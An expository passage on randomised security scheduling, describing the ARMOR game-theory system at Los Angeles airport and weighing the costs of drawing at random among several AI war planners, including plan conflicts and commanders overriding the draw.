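Police at Los Angeles airport have used random choice to decide where to put checkpoints. Before 2007, they put a checkpoint on one of the roads into the airport each day in a fixed, repeating sequence. An attacker who watched for long enough could have worked out which road would be clear. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, the program that replaced this sequence in August 2007 and began scheduling dog patrols that November.

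ARMOR treats each time slot as a game in which the police set the probability of each combination of checkpoints and the attacker then picks a target. It assumes the attacker knows these probabilities. The police estimate how much damage an attack on each road would do, how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker, and how common different kinds of attacker are, from petty criminals to well-funded terrorists. ARMOR then calculates the probabilities that give the police the best average result. With two checkpoints for roads A, B and C, where C matters much less, it might give A and B a 70% chance, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. It picks one pair at random using these probabilities and shows it to the police.

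An attacker would learn little from a copy of ARMOR beyond what it was designed to assume attackers already know. The finished schedule would be much more useful to them. Since the police can schedule and save several days at a time, they have to keep each schedule secret until they have used it.

ARMOR's developers scored its schedules much higher than ones that chose every option equally often. In their scoring, three dog teams on an ARMOR schedule protected the airport better than six on an evenly random one. These scores depend on the police's estimates of damage, although multiplying the harm from a successful attack by four changed the checkpoint schedules very little. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that ARMOR's schedules also beat evenly random ones in laboratory games where people tried to steal gold guarded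 by pirates.

It's harder to tell how much safer the airport became. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints turned up firearms, but there is no figure for how many the old sequence would have caught. Switching ARMOR on and off for comparison would have been impractical and perhaps unethical, and nobody can count any attacks it deterred. Taylor and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ARMOR, rely partly on the favourable opinions of police and outside security experts.

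Randomising is also easier at an airport than in a war. Airport police make much the same choice every day, and an unlucky draw one day doesn't affect the next day's draw. Even the largest dog-patrol game had only 784 possible deployments across eight terminals. A planner could probably randomise convoys and patrols in the same way, but it would be hard to list all the possible campaigns, let alone estimate how each would fare against every enemy response.

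### What randomising and voting cost

The owner's other planners will usually be weaker than its best one. Suppose that drawing at random among four planners loses an average of one point per decision through ordinary mistakes, and that a successful exploit loses the owner 100 points once. If the rival has copied the best planner and t is 0.3, drawing at random lowers the exploit's chance of success from 90% to 43% and reduces the expected loss by about 47 points. Drawing at random is therefore worthwhile in a war with fewer than 47 decisions. If there is only a 10% chance that the rival has a copy, that limit falls to about five decisions. The owner might do better to use its best planner for routine work and draw at random only for decisions such as committing the reserve. Weaker planners may also be easier to exploit, since Alecci and colleagues found that attacks transferred best to the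 image models that were least accurate at their normal task.

Choosing a planner at random for each decision can also make the decisions in a campaign conflict. One planner might send the tankers south to support a landing there, and the next might plan the landing in the north. If ten decisions have to fit together and each goes to one of four planners at random, the chance that the same planner makes all ten is about one in 260,000. Each planner could read the previous orders before adding its own, but it might still abandon a plan halfway through because it would have chosen a different one at the start.

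The owner could avoid this by choosing one planner at random for the whole campaign. But a rival that had copied all four might recognise the one in use from its first few moves. Choosing at random among complete plans has the same problem, so the owner would want plans that start the same way and diverge as late as possible.

Commanders may also override the random choice. Suppose that in the convoy game, an uneasy commander cancels half of the riskier northern trips and sends those ships south. The convoy then goes north only one time in six instead of one in three, and an attacker who always ambushes the south takes 4.17 on average. The changes lose half of the advantage that random choice had over always going south. Each change might seem prudent to the commander, and an inquiry would probably agree.

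ARMOR lets police force or forbid a checkpoint when they have specific intelligence, but Pita and colleagues warn that frequent changes could destroy the schedule's guarantees. The program alerts users who forbid a very likely choice or force a very unlikely one, but leaves the decision to them. Taylor and colleagues report that in practice users didn't change ARMOR's schedules. Officers did object when early dog-patrol schedules specified every movement, and they preferred a looser version that let them respond to events.

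A military could ask its officers to reject unacceptable plans before the draw rather than afterwards, and then recalculate the probabilities for the remaining plans. That would work as long as several plans remained. If the officers rejected every plan that looked risky, only one might be left, and a rival that knew how cautious they were could predict it without a copy of the planner.
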